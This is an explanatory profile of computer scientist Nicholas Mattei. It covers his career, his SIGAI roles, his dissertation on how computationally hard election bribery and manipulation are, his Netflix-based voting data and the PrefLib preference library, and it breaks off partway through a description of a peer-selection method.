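# Nicholas Mattei: career and work in computational social choice and AI ethics

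## Career, professional service and the field he works in

Nicholas Mattei is a computer scientist at Tulane University in New Orleans. He studies how people and machines make decisions based on preferences. Much of his work is in computational social choice, which uses the tools of computer science to study group decisions such as voting and allocation. He has published more than 100 academic articles, according to his Tulane faculty page. Since July 2025 he has chaired SIGAI, the special interest group on artificial intelligence of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

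### Kentucky, NASA and Padua

Mattei earned all his degrees at the University of Kentucky. The vita in his doctoral dissertation, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2012), lists bachelor's degrees in computer science (May 2006) and computer engineering (August 2006), and a master's in computer science (May 2010). He finished his doctorate in 2012 under the supervision of Judy Goldsmith, a professor of computer science at Kentucky.

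His early jobs were in space engineering. He interned at NASA's Glenn Research Center in Cleveland in 2004, where he tested real-time Linux software, and at the Ames Research Center in California in 2005, where he worked on a wireless emergency stop for the K-10 lunar rover. From 2007 to 2011 he worked for Ames as an aerospace technologist. Those years overlap with his graduate study, and in his dissertation's acknowledgments he thanks Goldsmith for her patience, including during "the time I tried to leave and go get a real job".

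At Ames he was a programmer and designer of embedded electronics for nano-satellites, according to an older version of Tulane University's page *Nicholas Mattei*. Nano-satellites are spacecraft that weigh a few kilograms. Between 2008 and 2010 he co-authored several NASA papers on COTSAT and a related project, which looked for ways to build small spacecraft cheaply for government and commercial users. Another paper, from 2010, covered the software that runs a nano-satellite's scientific payload. He and two colleagues also submitted a star tracker design to the Ames patent office. A star tracker uses the stars in view to determine which way a spacecraft is pointing. The nano-satellite team received an Ames honor award in 2010.

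He taught throughout this period. The Kentucky computer science department named him its outstanding teaching assistant in 2008, and he was a finalist for a university-wide teaching award in 2011. In 2012 he was an instructor at a community college in Lexington.

In the summer of 2011 he was a visiting researcher at the University of Padua, where Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who works on preferences, hosted him. The National Science Foundation paid for the visit as part of a doctoral programme at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Rossi then joined his dissertation committee as an outside member and later became his main co-author on AI ethics.

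### Sydney, IBM and Tulane

After his doctorate, Mattei moved to Sydney to work at NICTA, Australia's research centre for information and communications technology, which later became part of Data61, a division of the national science agency CSIRO. He was a senior researcher there in Toby Walsh's group, and in 2013 he and Walsh launched PrefLib, a public library of preference data. While working as a researcher, he also held a teaching appointment at the University of New South Wales, which began in September 2012, according to his profile on The Org, a website that compiles career profiles.

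He then joined IBM as a research staff member at the T.J. Watson laboratory in New York. He belonged to its Reasoning Lab and worked on question answering, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), decision making, and the ethics of AI.

The Org lists January 2019 as the start of his Tulane job, so the IBM post had presumably ended by then. Tulane's biographies give the two posts in the same order but without years.

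He came to Tulane as an assistant professor. The organisers of the IJCAI conference planned for January 2021 chose him as one of 14 researchers worldwide to give an "early career spotlight" talk. Tulane University's *Tulane researcher recognized for work in artificial intelligence* reported both this and a one-year, $40,000 IBM award for research on AI systems that learn, adapt and decide in complex environments. He was an associate professor by June 2024, when McCrory (2024) reported a larger grant in *AI professor at Tulane wins CAREER award from National Science Foundation*, and he still holds that rank.

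He is also co-director of the Tulane Center for Community Engaged AI, and The Murphy Institute, Tulane's centre for political economy and ethics, lists him among its affiliated faculty. His regular courses include discrete mathematics, data science, artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems. Tulane University's *News & Events* reported in September 2024 that Mattei and two other professors served on committees the university had set up on AI in the classroom and generative AI in research.

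### Service to the profession

SIGAI dates from 1966. ACM SIGAI describes its mission as promoting the growth and use of AI techniques throughout computing, and it serves researchers, teachers, practitioners and students. Much of its work involves conferences. The major AI conferences have historically not been ACM events, so the group concentrates on those that combine AI with another field, such as robotics, software engineering or ethics. For 2022 and 2023, the *SIGAI Annual Report* (Das, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) lists seven conferences that SIGAI sponsored and 14 more that it supported under cooperation agreements. The group also gives three major awards, makes travel grants, publishes a newsletter, and runs a job fair with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). More than 150 job-seekers registered for the fair in February 2023.

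Mattei was first appointed to office in SIGAI, then elected vice-chair. *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* (Koenig, Das and colleagues, 2019) lists him as AI and Society Officer, alongside a separate Ethics Officer, though his older Tulane biography gives his title as "AI, Ethics, and Society Officer". During his first year as vice-chair, which was also the first year of the pandemic, one conference that SIGAI sponsored was cancelled and another moved online at short notice. *SIGAI Annual Report* (Das, Mattei and colleagues, 2020) explains that the group had enough in reserve to absorb its share of the losses.

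In Tulane's account of the election, *Tulane's Nicholas Mattei Elected Chair of ACM SIGAI*, Feulner (2025) mistakenly wrote that members had "re-elected" Mattei and that he brought six years of experience as chair. He had not been chair before. WashU Engineering's *Das elected chair of ACM's artificial intelligence group* reported in 2019 that Sanmay Das had won the office for a three-year term, and ACM's record of Das's positions lists him as chair until 2025. The annual reports for 2019–20 and 2022–23, the later of which runs to August 2023, both name Das as chair and Mattei as vice-chair. Mattei probably stayed on as vice-chair until 2025, as Das did as chair, which would explain the six years.

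His current term at ACM SIGAI runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2028. Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester is vice-chair, and Alan Tsang of Carleton University is secretary and treasurer. Mattei also sits on the editorial board of the group's newsletter, *AI Matters* (2026).

Outside SIGAI, he has been public relations coordinator of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and has reviewed for it and several other journals. He has also served on the programme committees that select papers for AAAI, IJCAI and the main European AI conference, and for more specialised meetings on multi-agent systems, AI ethics and computational social choice.

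### Voting rules and majority cycles

Mattei and Jihie Kim were the two candidates on the 2025 ballot for SIGAI chair, according to ACM. When there are only two candidates, a majority prefers one of them unless there is a tie, and no voter can gain by voting for the one she likes less. The difficulties that social choice theorists study arise when there are three or more candidates.

The field's basic input is the preference order, one person's ranking of the options. An order is strict if it has no ties and complete if it ranks every option. A voting rule turns a set of preference orders into a winner or a group ranking. Many rules do this by assigning points. Under plurality, the most widely used rule, each voter's first choice gets one point and the others get none. Under the Borda rule, with *m* options, a first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on down to zero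 for the last.

The two rules can disagree about the same voters. Suppose nine people rank candidates A, B and C like this:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Plurality elects A, with four votes to three for C and two for B. A Borda ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points to the voter's first, second and third choices, so B wins under Borda with 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, while A has 4 × 2 = 8 and C has 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

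The Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 book more or less founded the subject, proposed a different test, comparing the candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others. Here it is B, who beats A by five votes to four and C by six to three. The plurality winner, A, loses both of its contests.

Condorcet's test has a gap, because some groups have no Condorcet winner. Three voters are enough to show it:

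| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a majority cycle, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each voter does. Plurality and Borda don't resolve the cycle because both give a three-way tie.

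A committee might try to settle the matter with two votes in a row, where the winner of the first faces the remaining option. The result then depends on the order, so whoever sets the agenda can pick the outcome without changing anybody's vote. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B.

Cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line, usually illustrated by political opinion from left to right, so that each voter likes options less the farther they lie from her favourite in either direction. If the voters are ordered by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because she and everyone whose favourite lies farther right prefer it, and together they are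 a majority. The same argument works for options to its right, so the middle voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

The nine voters above fit the line A–B–C, and the fifth of them, counting from the A end, has B as her favourite. The three voters in the cycle fit no line, because a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, and in the cycle each option is last for somebody. Mattei has spent a good part of his career collecting data that bear on how often real voters produce cycles and how often their preferences are single-peaked.

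### Tampering and computational difficulty

Manipulation means voting against one's true preferences to get a better outcome. Among the nine voters, A wins under plurality, but the two who rank B first like A least. If they vote for C, C wins by five to four, which they prefer. The three supporters of C could likewise elect B, their second choice, by voting for B. But if both groups switch at once, B gets three votes, C gets two, and A still wins, so a manipulator needs to know what the others will do.

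In a bribery problem, the question is whether an outsider with a fixed budget can change enough votes to get a chosen outcome. Suppose each of the nine votes costs one dollar. Making C win under plurality takes one dollar, to move one of A's voters to C. Making B win outright takes two, because moving one of A's voters to B only produces a three-way tie. Mattei points out that "bribery" is a harsh word for what is often a problem of resource allocation. A campaign deciding where to send its canvassers faces the same calculation.

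A third kind of tampering, called control, changes the conditions of the election rather than the votes, for instance by adding or removing candidates or choosing the order of the contests, as in the committee above.

Voting rules cannot, in general, prevent manipulation. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers every rule that always picks a single winner and under which at least three options can win. Unless such a rule simply follows one voter, a dictator, there is some set of preferences at which a voter gains by misreporting their own. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem extends the result to rules that may return several tied winners.

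The theorem proves that an opportunity for manipulation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Around 1990, the operations researcher John Bartholdi and his colleagues proposed using this difficulty as a defence, since people may not manage to work out a successful manipulation if it takes too much computing. Cryptography relies on the same idea, because anyone with enough time could read the secret message.

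Computer scientists define "too much computing" by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A problem counts as easy if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. The class of such yes-or-no problems is P. The class NP, which includes P, contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution that quickly. Bribery under plurality is in NP because anyone with a list of bribes can add up the prices and recount the votes.

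Finding the list may be harder. One can always try every possible set of voters to bribe, but 50 voters have 2<sup>50</sup> subsets, about a quadrillion, whereas 50 cubed is only 125,000. For plurality with equal prices, a short calculation like the one above is enough. For other voting rules and other ways of paying, the problem can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance.

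To prove that a bribery problem is NP-hard, a researcher takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and gives a fast procedure for converting each of its instances into a bribery instance with the same yes-or-no answer. A fast algorithm for the bribery problem would then also solve the older problem quickly. If the bribery problem is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

Mattei acknowledges a standing objection to relying on NP-hardness for protection, which is that it describes the worst case. An NP-hard problem can still be easy on most of the instances that come up, and many real elections have so few candidates or voters that trying every possibility is practical.

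From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice protected the election of its head of state, the doge, by using ten rounds that mixed lotteries with votes. The first lottery drew thirty members of the Great Council, and a second reduced them to nine. The nine elected forty, a lottery cut the forty to twelve, the twelve elected twenty-five, and so on until a final college of 41 chose the doge with at least 25 votes. A briber could not know whom to pay, because nobody knew who would be voting in the next round. Most of the research on manipulation and bribery that Mattei read as a student assumed instead that the person tampering knows exactly how everyone will vote. In his dissertation, he studied what happens without that assumption.

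## The Kentucky dissertation: election tampering and evidence from voting data

In his dissertation, Mattei mainly asks how much information it takes to make tampering with an election computationally hard. When the person tampering knows every vote in advance, many common voting rules offer little protection. Suppose a voter in a plurality election with ten candidates has seen all the other ballots. She can do ten sums, adding her vote to each candidate's total in turn, to see who would win each time, and then choose the result she likes best.

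If someone trying to tamper with an election has only poll data, many sets of ballots are possible, and in a large election there are too many to check one by one. Mattei looked for shortcuts, or for proofs that the problem was NP-hard, in several models of voting.

### Lobbying with uncertain votes

*The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (Binkele-Raible, Erdélyi et al., 2009), which Mattei and Goldsmith wrote with four co-authors, models lobbying in which money changes only the probability of a yes vote. Computer scientists who had previously studied lobbying assumed that a politician who takes enough money will vote as the donor wants. In the 2009 model, several voters decide several yes-or-no issues, and an outsider called "The Lobby" wants every issue to pass. It has a fixed budget and knows each voter's probability of voting yes on each issue and the price of raising that probability.

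The dissertation's running example has two voters and three issues. On the third issue, voter 1 starts with a 0.5 probability of voting yes and voter 2 with 0.4. The table gives the price, in dollars, of raising each voter to a higher probability:

| Voter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 15 | 25 | 70 | 90 | 150 |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 180 | 300 | 450 |

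How much The Lobby must spend depends on what counts as winning. Mattei uses three definitions, each with a threshold, which is 0.5 here:

- Average majority: the voters' average probability must exceed the threshold. The cheapest way is to pay voter 1 $25, which raises her to 0.7 and the average to 0.55.
- Strict majority: more than half the voters must each exceed the threshold. With two voters that means both of them, and raising both to 0.6 costs $15 + $90 = $105.
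- Probabilistic majority: the probability that a majority votes yes must exceed the threshold. Two voters at 0.6 both vote yes with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The cheapest combination that works is 0.8 for voter 1 and 0.7 for voter 2, which gives 0.56 and costs $70 + $100 = $170.

The Lobby may also face limits on how it can spend. In microbribery, it pays a chosen voter on a chosen issue, as above. In issue bribery, it picks an issue and the money is split equally among all voters. An average majority then costs $50 instead of $25, because voter 2 also gets $25, which is too little to move him. In voter bribery, The Lobby picks a voter and the money is split equally among all the issues.

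The problem's difficulty depends on these choices. Microbribery is in P for strict and average majorities because The Lobby can deal with each issue separately. For a strict majority, it calculates the cost of pushing each voter over the threshold, buys the cheapest voters until it has enough, and adds up the totals across issues. Issue bribery is also in P for these two definitions, but voter bribery is NP-complete under all three. In voter bribery, one payment moves a voter on every issue at once, so The Lobby has to find a set of voters who together secure all the issues.

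For probabilistic majorities, Mattei showed that microbribery and issue bribery are in NP but could not establish whether they are NP-hard. He also considered a version in which issues have different weights and The Lobby must pass issues with a certain total weight. In this version, all nine combinations of spending method and definition are NP-complete. Binkele-Raible and colleagues showed that some of the hard lobbying problems are still tractable when a particular quantity, such as the budget, is small.

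Mattei concluded that uncertainty generally makes tampering harder, although he called the results mixed and attributed much of the variation to modelling choices. His proofs support the point about modelling more than the one about uncertainty. The NP-hardness proof for voter bribery uses voters whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the problem is already hard when The Lobby knows every vote. The proof for weighted issues with microbribery or issue bribery needs only one voter, whose votes are also certain. The bundling of payments and the weighting of issues make these problems hard.

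### Fixing sports tournaments

With Goldsmith and Andrew Klapper, a member of his dissertation committee, Mattei applied a similar model to sport. The briber knows each competitor's probability of beating each of the others. He can pay competitors to play worse but not better, and must pay all bribes before the first match. They studied three formats: the knockout cup, the round robin (everyone plays everyone), and the challenge tournament (the winner of each match meets the next challenger). Each corresponds to a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time.

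One of the dissertation's examples shows why spending a budget well can be difficult. A champion must beat three challengers in a row and has a 25% chance against each, so her chance of winning the tournament is about 1.6%. The briber has $20. For $13, the first challenger will lose for certain. For $10 each, the other two will play badly enough to give the champion a 75% chance against them. Bribing the first challenger offers the biggest gain per dollar, but it leaves $7, which is too little to bribe another, and raises the champion's chance of winning the tournament to 6.25%. Bribing the other two raises it to about 14%.

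When match results are certain, working out whether a coalition of competitors can make a favourite win by throwing matches is easy in all three formats. Mattei found that this stays easy in challenge tournaments when only the probabilities of the results are known. For cups, he could show only that the problem is in NP. In a round robin, even working out the favourite's chance of winning may be hard, since twenty teams play 190 matches, which can turn out in 2<sup>190</sup> ways. Mattei strongly believed that this calculation is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem, but he had no proof.

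Mattei proved that bribery is NP-complete in challenge and cup tournaments if the briber must spend the budget exactly. But in the challenge proof the briber's favourite wins whatever happens, and the problem is hard because the briber must find prices that add up to the right total. Other questions are easy in all three formats, such as whether the favourite has any chance of winning and what it would cost to give her one.

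A longer version of the tournament paper, with Martin Mundhenk as a fourth author, came out in 2015, and *Parameterized Analysis of Bribery in Challenge the Champ Tournaments* (2024) returns to the champion's problem. Other researchers have studied different kinds of uncertainty. In *Election with Bribed Voter Uncertainty* (2018), for instance, a bribed voter may stay at home or get caught, so the vote may not count. The best support for Mattei's original hunch is in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016), which shows that many cases where manipulation is easy with complete information become hard when the manipulator lacks even a little of it.

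### Preferences with conditions

The dissertation also considers voters whose preferences depend on one another. Mattei did this work with Maria Silvia Pini, K. Brent Venable and Rossi, his host in Padua. Their usual example is a group of friends choosing a meal together. Two options for each of three courses give eight possible meals, but 20 such choices would give more than a million, too many for anyone to rank.

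A CP-net, short for "conditional preference network", avoids the long ranking. It is a compact graph that records a preference for each choice and any other choices on which that preference depends. Here are three diners' preferences:

| Diner | Starter | Main course | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup | Meat | Red |
| 2 | Salad | Fish | White with fish, red with meat |
| 3 | Salad | Fish | White with salad and fish, otherwise red |

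If the diners vote on one course at a time, salad, fish and white wine each win by two votes to one. Someone who wants them to have soup, meat and red wine needs to bribe only diner 2, and only on the starter and main course. Soup and meat then win by two to one, and all three diners prefer red wine with that meal.

*Bribery in Voting Over Combinatorial Domains Is Easy* shows that when voters decide one issue at a time and the price of a bribe depends on which preferences they change, the briber can buy the cheapest majority on each issue in turn. Bribery is also easy in many cases where people vote on all the issues at once. The result for *k*-approval, where each voter approves of their top *k* options, surprised Mattei. In ordinary elections, bribery under this rule is NP-complete when *k* is three or more, but with CP-nets it is in P if *k* is a power of two and the briber pays either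 a flat fee per voter or a price per change.

However, bribery in issue-by-issue voting is NP-complete if a flat fee buys any number of changes from a voter, for much the same reason as voter bribery in the lobbying model. It is also usually NP-complete if some votes carry more weight than others. Mattei left open the case in which people vote on whole meals and every change has its own price, though he suspected it was hard.

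He suggested that the easy results might arise because CP-nets make voting easy to tamper with, or because "we have over-constrained the problem". The result for *k*-approval points to the second explanation. Mattei assumed that all voters use the same order of issues to settle comparisons that their CP-nets leave open, though real diners would probably vary more. Under this assumption, two voters with the same favourite meal also have the same top two, top four and top eight, so a briber who changes a voter's favourite also determines the voter's other approvals.

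Later researchers looked for harder versions of the problem. Dorn and Krüger (2014), in *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets*, included one in which the briber is not allowed to pay anyone to vote for his preferred candidate. *Often harder than in the Constructive Case* (2015) found that bribery is often harder when the aim is to stop a candidate from winning than when it is to make one win.

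### Elections made from film ratings

These proofs don't show what real preferences look like, and researchers had few ballots to study. One well-known study covered five elections at the American Psychological Association, and another covered 36 votes in unions and professional bodies. Mattei used film ratings that Netflix had released for a public contest. The data contained 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users, on a scale from 1 to 5. He thought the ratings were more sincere than most survey answers because users who rated honestly would get better recommendations.

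To create an election, he took three films as the candidates. A user's ratings of 5, 3 and 1 became a vote ranking them in that order. A user who had given two of the films the same rating had no vote. He used only sets of three films with at least 350 votes, a minimum he took from an earlier study so that he could compare results.

Nearly a trillion combinations of three films were possible, so Mattei randomly split the films into ten samples of 1,777 and searched within each. This produced 14,003,522 three-candidate elections. He then tried adding a fourth film to each and found 11,362,358 four-candidate elections. The median three-candidate election had around 600 votes, and the largest had 24,670.

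Majority cycles were very rare. Cycles involving all the candidates appeared in at most 0.11% of elections in any sample. In the four-candidate elections, cycles among only some of the candidates were a little more common, but appeared in less than 0.4% of any sample. At least 98.7% of the elections in every sample had a Condorcet winner.

Mattei then measured each rule's Condorcet efficiency, which is how often it picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Besides plurality and Borda, he tested 2-approval and the repeated alternative vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until someone has a majority. The ranges below cover the ten samples:

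| Voting rule | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 95.6–97.3% | 90.5–97.1% |
| 2-approval | 86.2–90.0% | 90.1–95.6% |
| Borda | 97.4–98.3% | 95.3–98.2% |
| Repeated alternative vote | 99.6–99.8% | 98.9–99.8% |

The voting rules agree far more often than one might expect from the textbook paradoxes. The 2-approval rule does worst with three candidates, where it picks the film that the fewest people rank last.

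Single-peaked preferences were rarer still. Only 1,453 of the three-candidate elections, or about one in 10,000, had a film that nobody ranked last. Among the four-candidate elections, the dissertation's table lists five that were single-peaked and eight that were "single-bottomed", a related pattern in which some candidate is never ranked first. (The text gives a total of ten, but the entries add up to 13.) However, in an election with 600 voters, one unusual ballot can be enough to keep preferences from being single-peaked, so they could be close to single-peaked much more often.

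Mattei also compared the elections with several statistical models that researchers use to generate artificial votes, including impartial culture, in which every preference order is equally likely. None matched the data well.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to political elections, because people may agree more about which films are good than about who should govern. Mattei gives the example that most people would rate *The Godfather* above *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus*. Such broad agreement makes cycles unlikely, but voters in a divided country may not agree as much.

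Mattei's selection of votes probably adds to the agreement. He counted only users who gave every film in an election a different rating, so a vote on four films had to use four of the five possible scores. This favours films that differ clearly in quality. He conceded that this was a selection bias and might help explain why so many elections had a Condorcet winner.

The fourteen million elections are also much weaker evidence than the same number held among separate groups of voters would be. The same users vote in many of them, and a single film can appear in nearly 1.6 million combinations within its sample, so a few popular films and active users could affect a large share of the results.

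The earlier studies of real ballots also found few cycles, and none in the five elections among psychologists. These studies are small, but their voters were choosing people for office, so they are a useful check on the film data. Together, the ballots and film data are fairly good evidence that cycles are uncommon, though not that they are as rare everywhere as they were on Netflix.

Mattei acknowledged that the Netflix chapter did not directly address manipulation or bribery. He took up manipulation the same year with Goldsmith and Forshee, another Kentucky researcher, in *An empirical study of voting rules and manipulation with large datasets* (2012). The dissertation also mentions a 2010 talk in which Toby Walsh called for a repository of voting data, and Mattei described his Netflix elections as the beginning of a response.

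## PrefLib and the Sydney years: collecting real preferences

In Sydney, Mattei and Walsh built the repository of voting data that Walsh had called for in 2010. PrefLib is a free website where researchers can download ballots, rankings and ratings. Its first 40 files, all from the founders' earlier papers, went online on 15 March 2013.

### Why the field needed data

In *PREFLIB*, the 2013 paper that introduced the library, Mattei and Walsh described research in computational social choice as largely theoretical. Walsh had already published several studies of how hard manipulation is in practice rather than in the worst case. Other researchers analysed the average case, which required assuming what an average election looks like. Many assumed impartial culture, although the few studies of real votes did not support it.

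In 1989, Bartholdi and his colleagues proposed computational difficulty as a defence against manipulation, but warned that good shortcuts "would weaken any practical import of our idea". Mattei and Walsh quoted this warning in *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective*, a book chapter about the library's first five years, and added that some NP-hardness proofs rely on huge elections that rarely occur.

Walsh had earlier helped build CSPLib, a library of test problems for another branch of AI, and the two founders admired the machine learning repository at the University of California, Irvine. Most research groups worked only on their own problems, and the founders hoped that shared data would let them compare their algorithms on the same ones. They preferred sources such as real elections and judged competitions to anonymous surveys, because voters and judges have a reason to answer honestly. They also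 saw a risk that a convenient library of rankings would distract researchers from asking whether a ranking describes what a person wants well.

### What a file looks like

PrefLib files are plain text, so that a programmer can write code to read them in a few minutes. Here is a shortened file in the current format for an invented election, in which six colleagues choose a lunch:

```
# NUMBER ALTERNATIVES: 3
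# NUMBER VOTERS: 6
# NUMBER UNIQUE ORDERS: 3
# ALTERNATIVE NAME 1: Curry
# ALTERNATIVE NAME 2: Pizza
# ALTERNATIVE NAME 3: Salad
3: 1,2,3
2: 2,1,3
1: 3,2,1
```

The last three lines contain the votes. Three people prefer curry to pizza and pizza to salad, two put pizza first and curry second, and one ranks salad first, pizza second and curry third. Curly brackets mark ties, so `3,{1,2}` would mean salad first, with curry and pizza tied for second.

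PrefLib's *Format Specification* defines separate file types for complete and incomplete orders, with and without ties. Each file also has a label showing any changes to the data. For example, "imbued" files contain added information, such as a tie placing all unranked candidates at the bottom of an incomplete ballot. Mattei and Walsh advised caution in drawing broad conclusions from such files.

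The 2013 paper includes a real file in full, in a slightly different layout. The file contains nine judges' rankings of 20 skaters in a qualifying group at the 1998 women's world figure skating championships. All nine judges put Maria Butyrskaya first, and eight put Anna Rechnio second. Two judges had a tie further down. No two judges gave the same complete ranking, so the file has nine lines of votes, each with a count of one.

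### Testing impartial culture

With these data, Mattei and Walsh could test impartial culture on a wider range of votes than before. They used 220 datasets of complete strict orders and 118 in which voters could leave candidates out. They calculated the Euclidean distance between the actual distribution of votes across the possible orders and the distribution that impartial culture predicts.

Under impartial culture, the six possible orders in the lunch election are equally likely, so each has a predicted share of 1/6. The actual shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the three orders in the file and zero for the other three. The squared differences add up to 4/36 + 1/36 + 0 + 3/36 = 8/36, and the distance is the square root of that sum, about 0.47. For comparison, Mattei and Walsh used an imaginary distribution in which every share differs from the predicted share by half of the predicted value.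 With three candidates, its distance is about 0.20.

Incomplete ballots needed a new version of the assumption. Mattei and Walsh made every possible ballot equally likely, including those that rank only some of the candidates. With *n* candidates, the probability of any particular ballot is

1 / Σ<sub>*i* = 1 to *n*</sub> [*i*! × (*n* choose *i*)]

Here *i* is the number of candidates that the voter ranks. There are (*n* choose *i*) ways to pick them and *i*! ways to order them. With three candidates, 3 × 1! = 3 ballots rank one candidate, 3 × 2! = 6 rank two, and 1 × 3! = 6 rank all three, so each of the 15 ballots has a probability of 1/15.

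Neither version fitted well. The real votes were generally farther from the prediction than the imaginary distribution was. Incomplete ballots fitted worst, especially with more than four or five candidates. This is not surprising, because many voters in the Irish, Glasgow and trade union elections named only a favourite. With ten candidates, only ten of the nearly ten million possible ballots name a single candidate, so the model predicts about one such voter in a million.

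Mattei and Walsh warned that they had too little data to draw many conclusions. Their distance measure makes the shortage worse, because even a group of voters who all choose their orders at random will be some distance from impartial culture. For six random voters and three candidates, the typical distance is about 0.37, so the lunch election's 0.47 means little. For 600 random voters it is under 0.04, and a result of 0.47 would be strong evidence that the voters were not choosing at random. The distances for elections with many candidates are also weak evidence. Ten candidates can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and even 5,000 random voters would typically be more than 50 times as far from impartial culture as the imaginary distribution.

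Elections with few candidates and many voters are more informative. One of PrefLib's files has 475 votes from the 2002 leadership election of Debian, a free software project, with three candidates and "None of the above". Under impartial culture, each of the 24 complete strict orders would get about 20 voters. The most common order has 100, and 335 voters put "None of the above" alone in last place.

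In the later *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) avoided the shortage of votes by counting only how often each candidate appears in each position. With ten candidates, that means 100 numbers for each election instead of 3.6 million. They drew 15 elections of 100 votes from each of eleven datasets now in PrefLib, including figure skating, Glasgow council elections and a survey about sushi. They then plotted the elections so that similar ones were close together.

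Except for several from sport, all the elections were closer to complete disorder, in which every ranking is equally common, than to complete agreement. Impartial culture is therefore more realistic than the 2013 distances might suggest, though most political elections still resembled the Mallows model, in which each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one shared ranking. Few elections had two camps with opposite rankings.

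One survey, about cities, closely resembled impartial culture, partly because people had ranked only six cities each and Szufa and colleagues had filled in the rest at random. Their measure can also miss structure, since some highly regular sets of preferences produce almost the same position counts as random votes.

Many researchers still don't use real data. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) surveyed papers from three major AI conferences. According to Szufa and colleagues, the survey covered more than 160 papers from 2009 to 2023, and nearly two-thirds of them used only artificial votes.

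### Growth and upkeep

In the retrospective, Mattei and Walsh reported that PrefLib had grown to more than 100,000 data files from over 40 sources, totaling more than 10 gigabytes. Later in the chapter they gave a count of over 5,000, which covers only the uncompressed files in the website's index. They did not explain the difference, but the other files were presumably in compressed archives.

The chapter's most striking finding is that none of PrefLib's more than 300 sets of complete strict orders was single-peaked, although theorists had often described single-peaked preferences as natural. This finding is not fully independent of Mattei's dissertation, because PrefLib's 200 elections made from the Netflix ratings probably account for most of those sets.

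The rankings in the skating file are not single-peaked either, even though the judges agreed closely about the best skaters. Elena Liashenko, Tanja Szewczenko and Tatyana Malinina were each ranked last of the three by at least one judge, which cannot happen with single-peaked preferences.

Mattei and Walsh had hoped to run competitions like the Netflix Prize, but gave up the idea after privacy lawsuits surrounding a planned sequel to that contest. They also could not see what the goal of a competition on voting data would be. Even so, at the end of the chapter they suggested a competition for programs that solve NP-hard voting problems.

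The website caused trouble too. Until 2015, a single spreadsheet file listed everything in the library, and it became too large to maintain. The founders then reorganised the data into self-describing folders, but they still tracked old versions by hand, posting dated copies of the whole collection. They had also underestimated the work of converting other people's data. They wrote that "we had two people", while comparable projects had full-time developers.

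They did attract data donors. They ran a workshop series called EXPLORE, partly to publicise the library, and by the time of the retrospective they had organised four workshops on voting data at the main conference on multi-agent systems. The organisation that runs the conference donated data to PrefLib showing which papers its reviewers had asked to review.

Mattei now maintains the library with Simon Rey, who co-wrote the 2024 survey. PrefLib has 75 datasets, which contain 15,500 files and take up more than 2.85 gigabytes. Since this is far fewer files than the retrospective reported, the two totals probably refer to different things.

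The number of files in PrefLib is a poor guide to the number of elections. About a third of the files in its list of datasets come from weekly rankings of American college sports teams. Others cover the Eurovision Song Contest, Polish local elections and French experiments with alternative voting methods. Another 2,710 files come from a Google DeepMind experiment in which groups of five people ranked statements that a language model had written to combine their opinions.

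The data and website code are now in public repositories, where anyone can report an error or propose a change. PrefLib-Tools, a Python package, reads and writes the files and can check for a Condorcet winner or single-peaked preferences. Other programmers also support the format, including in *prefio* (Everest and Vukcevic, 2025), which provides similar functions for R, a language popular with statisticians.

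Mattei has continued to argue for this kind of work. In *Closing the Loop* (2020), he called data, system building and human interaction as important as theoretical results. In *Computational Social Choice* (Baumeister, Berker and colleagues, 2026), he and nine co-authors still considered the field mainly theoretical. They urged researchers to start from a concrete problem and build something people can use, and noted that universities undervalue the work of maintaining such tools. They also revived the idea of competitions, but with a clearer goal. Researchers would propose solutions to a real problem, and the people who face that problem would judge the proposals.

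### Choosing winners from among the voters

During his Sydney years, Mattei also worked on peer selection, in which a group chooses some of its own members for grants or prizes. The US National Science Foundation tried this in 2014 with 131 grant proposals. Each applicant reviewed seven other proposals and earned bonus points for agreeing with the consensus, which rewarded guessing what other reviewers thought. Without the bonus, applicants could improve their own chances by giving their rivals low marks.

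Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, designed a method in which no one can improve their own chance by misreporting. Mattei and Walsh were among the five authors, who had presented an earlier version at the AAAI conference. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the people into clusters of equal or nearly equal size.
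2. Ask each person to score several people outside her own cluster, and scale her scores so that they add up to 1.
3. Add up the points that each cluster receives, and give it the same proportion of the available places.
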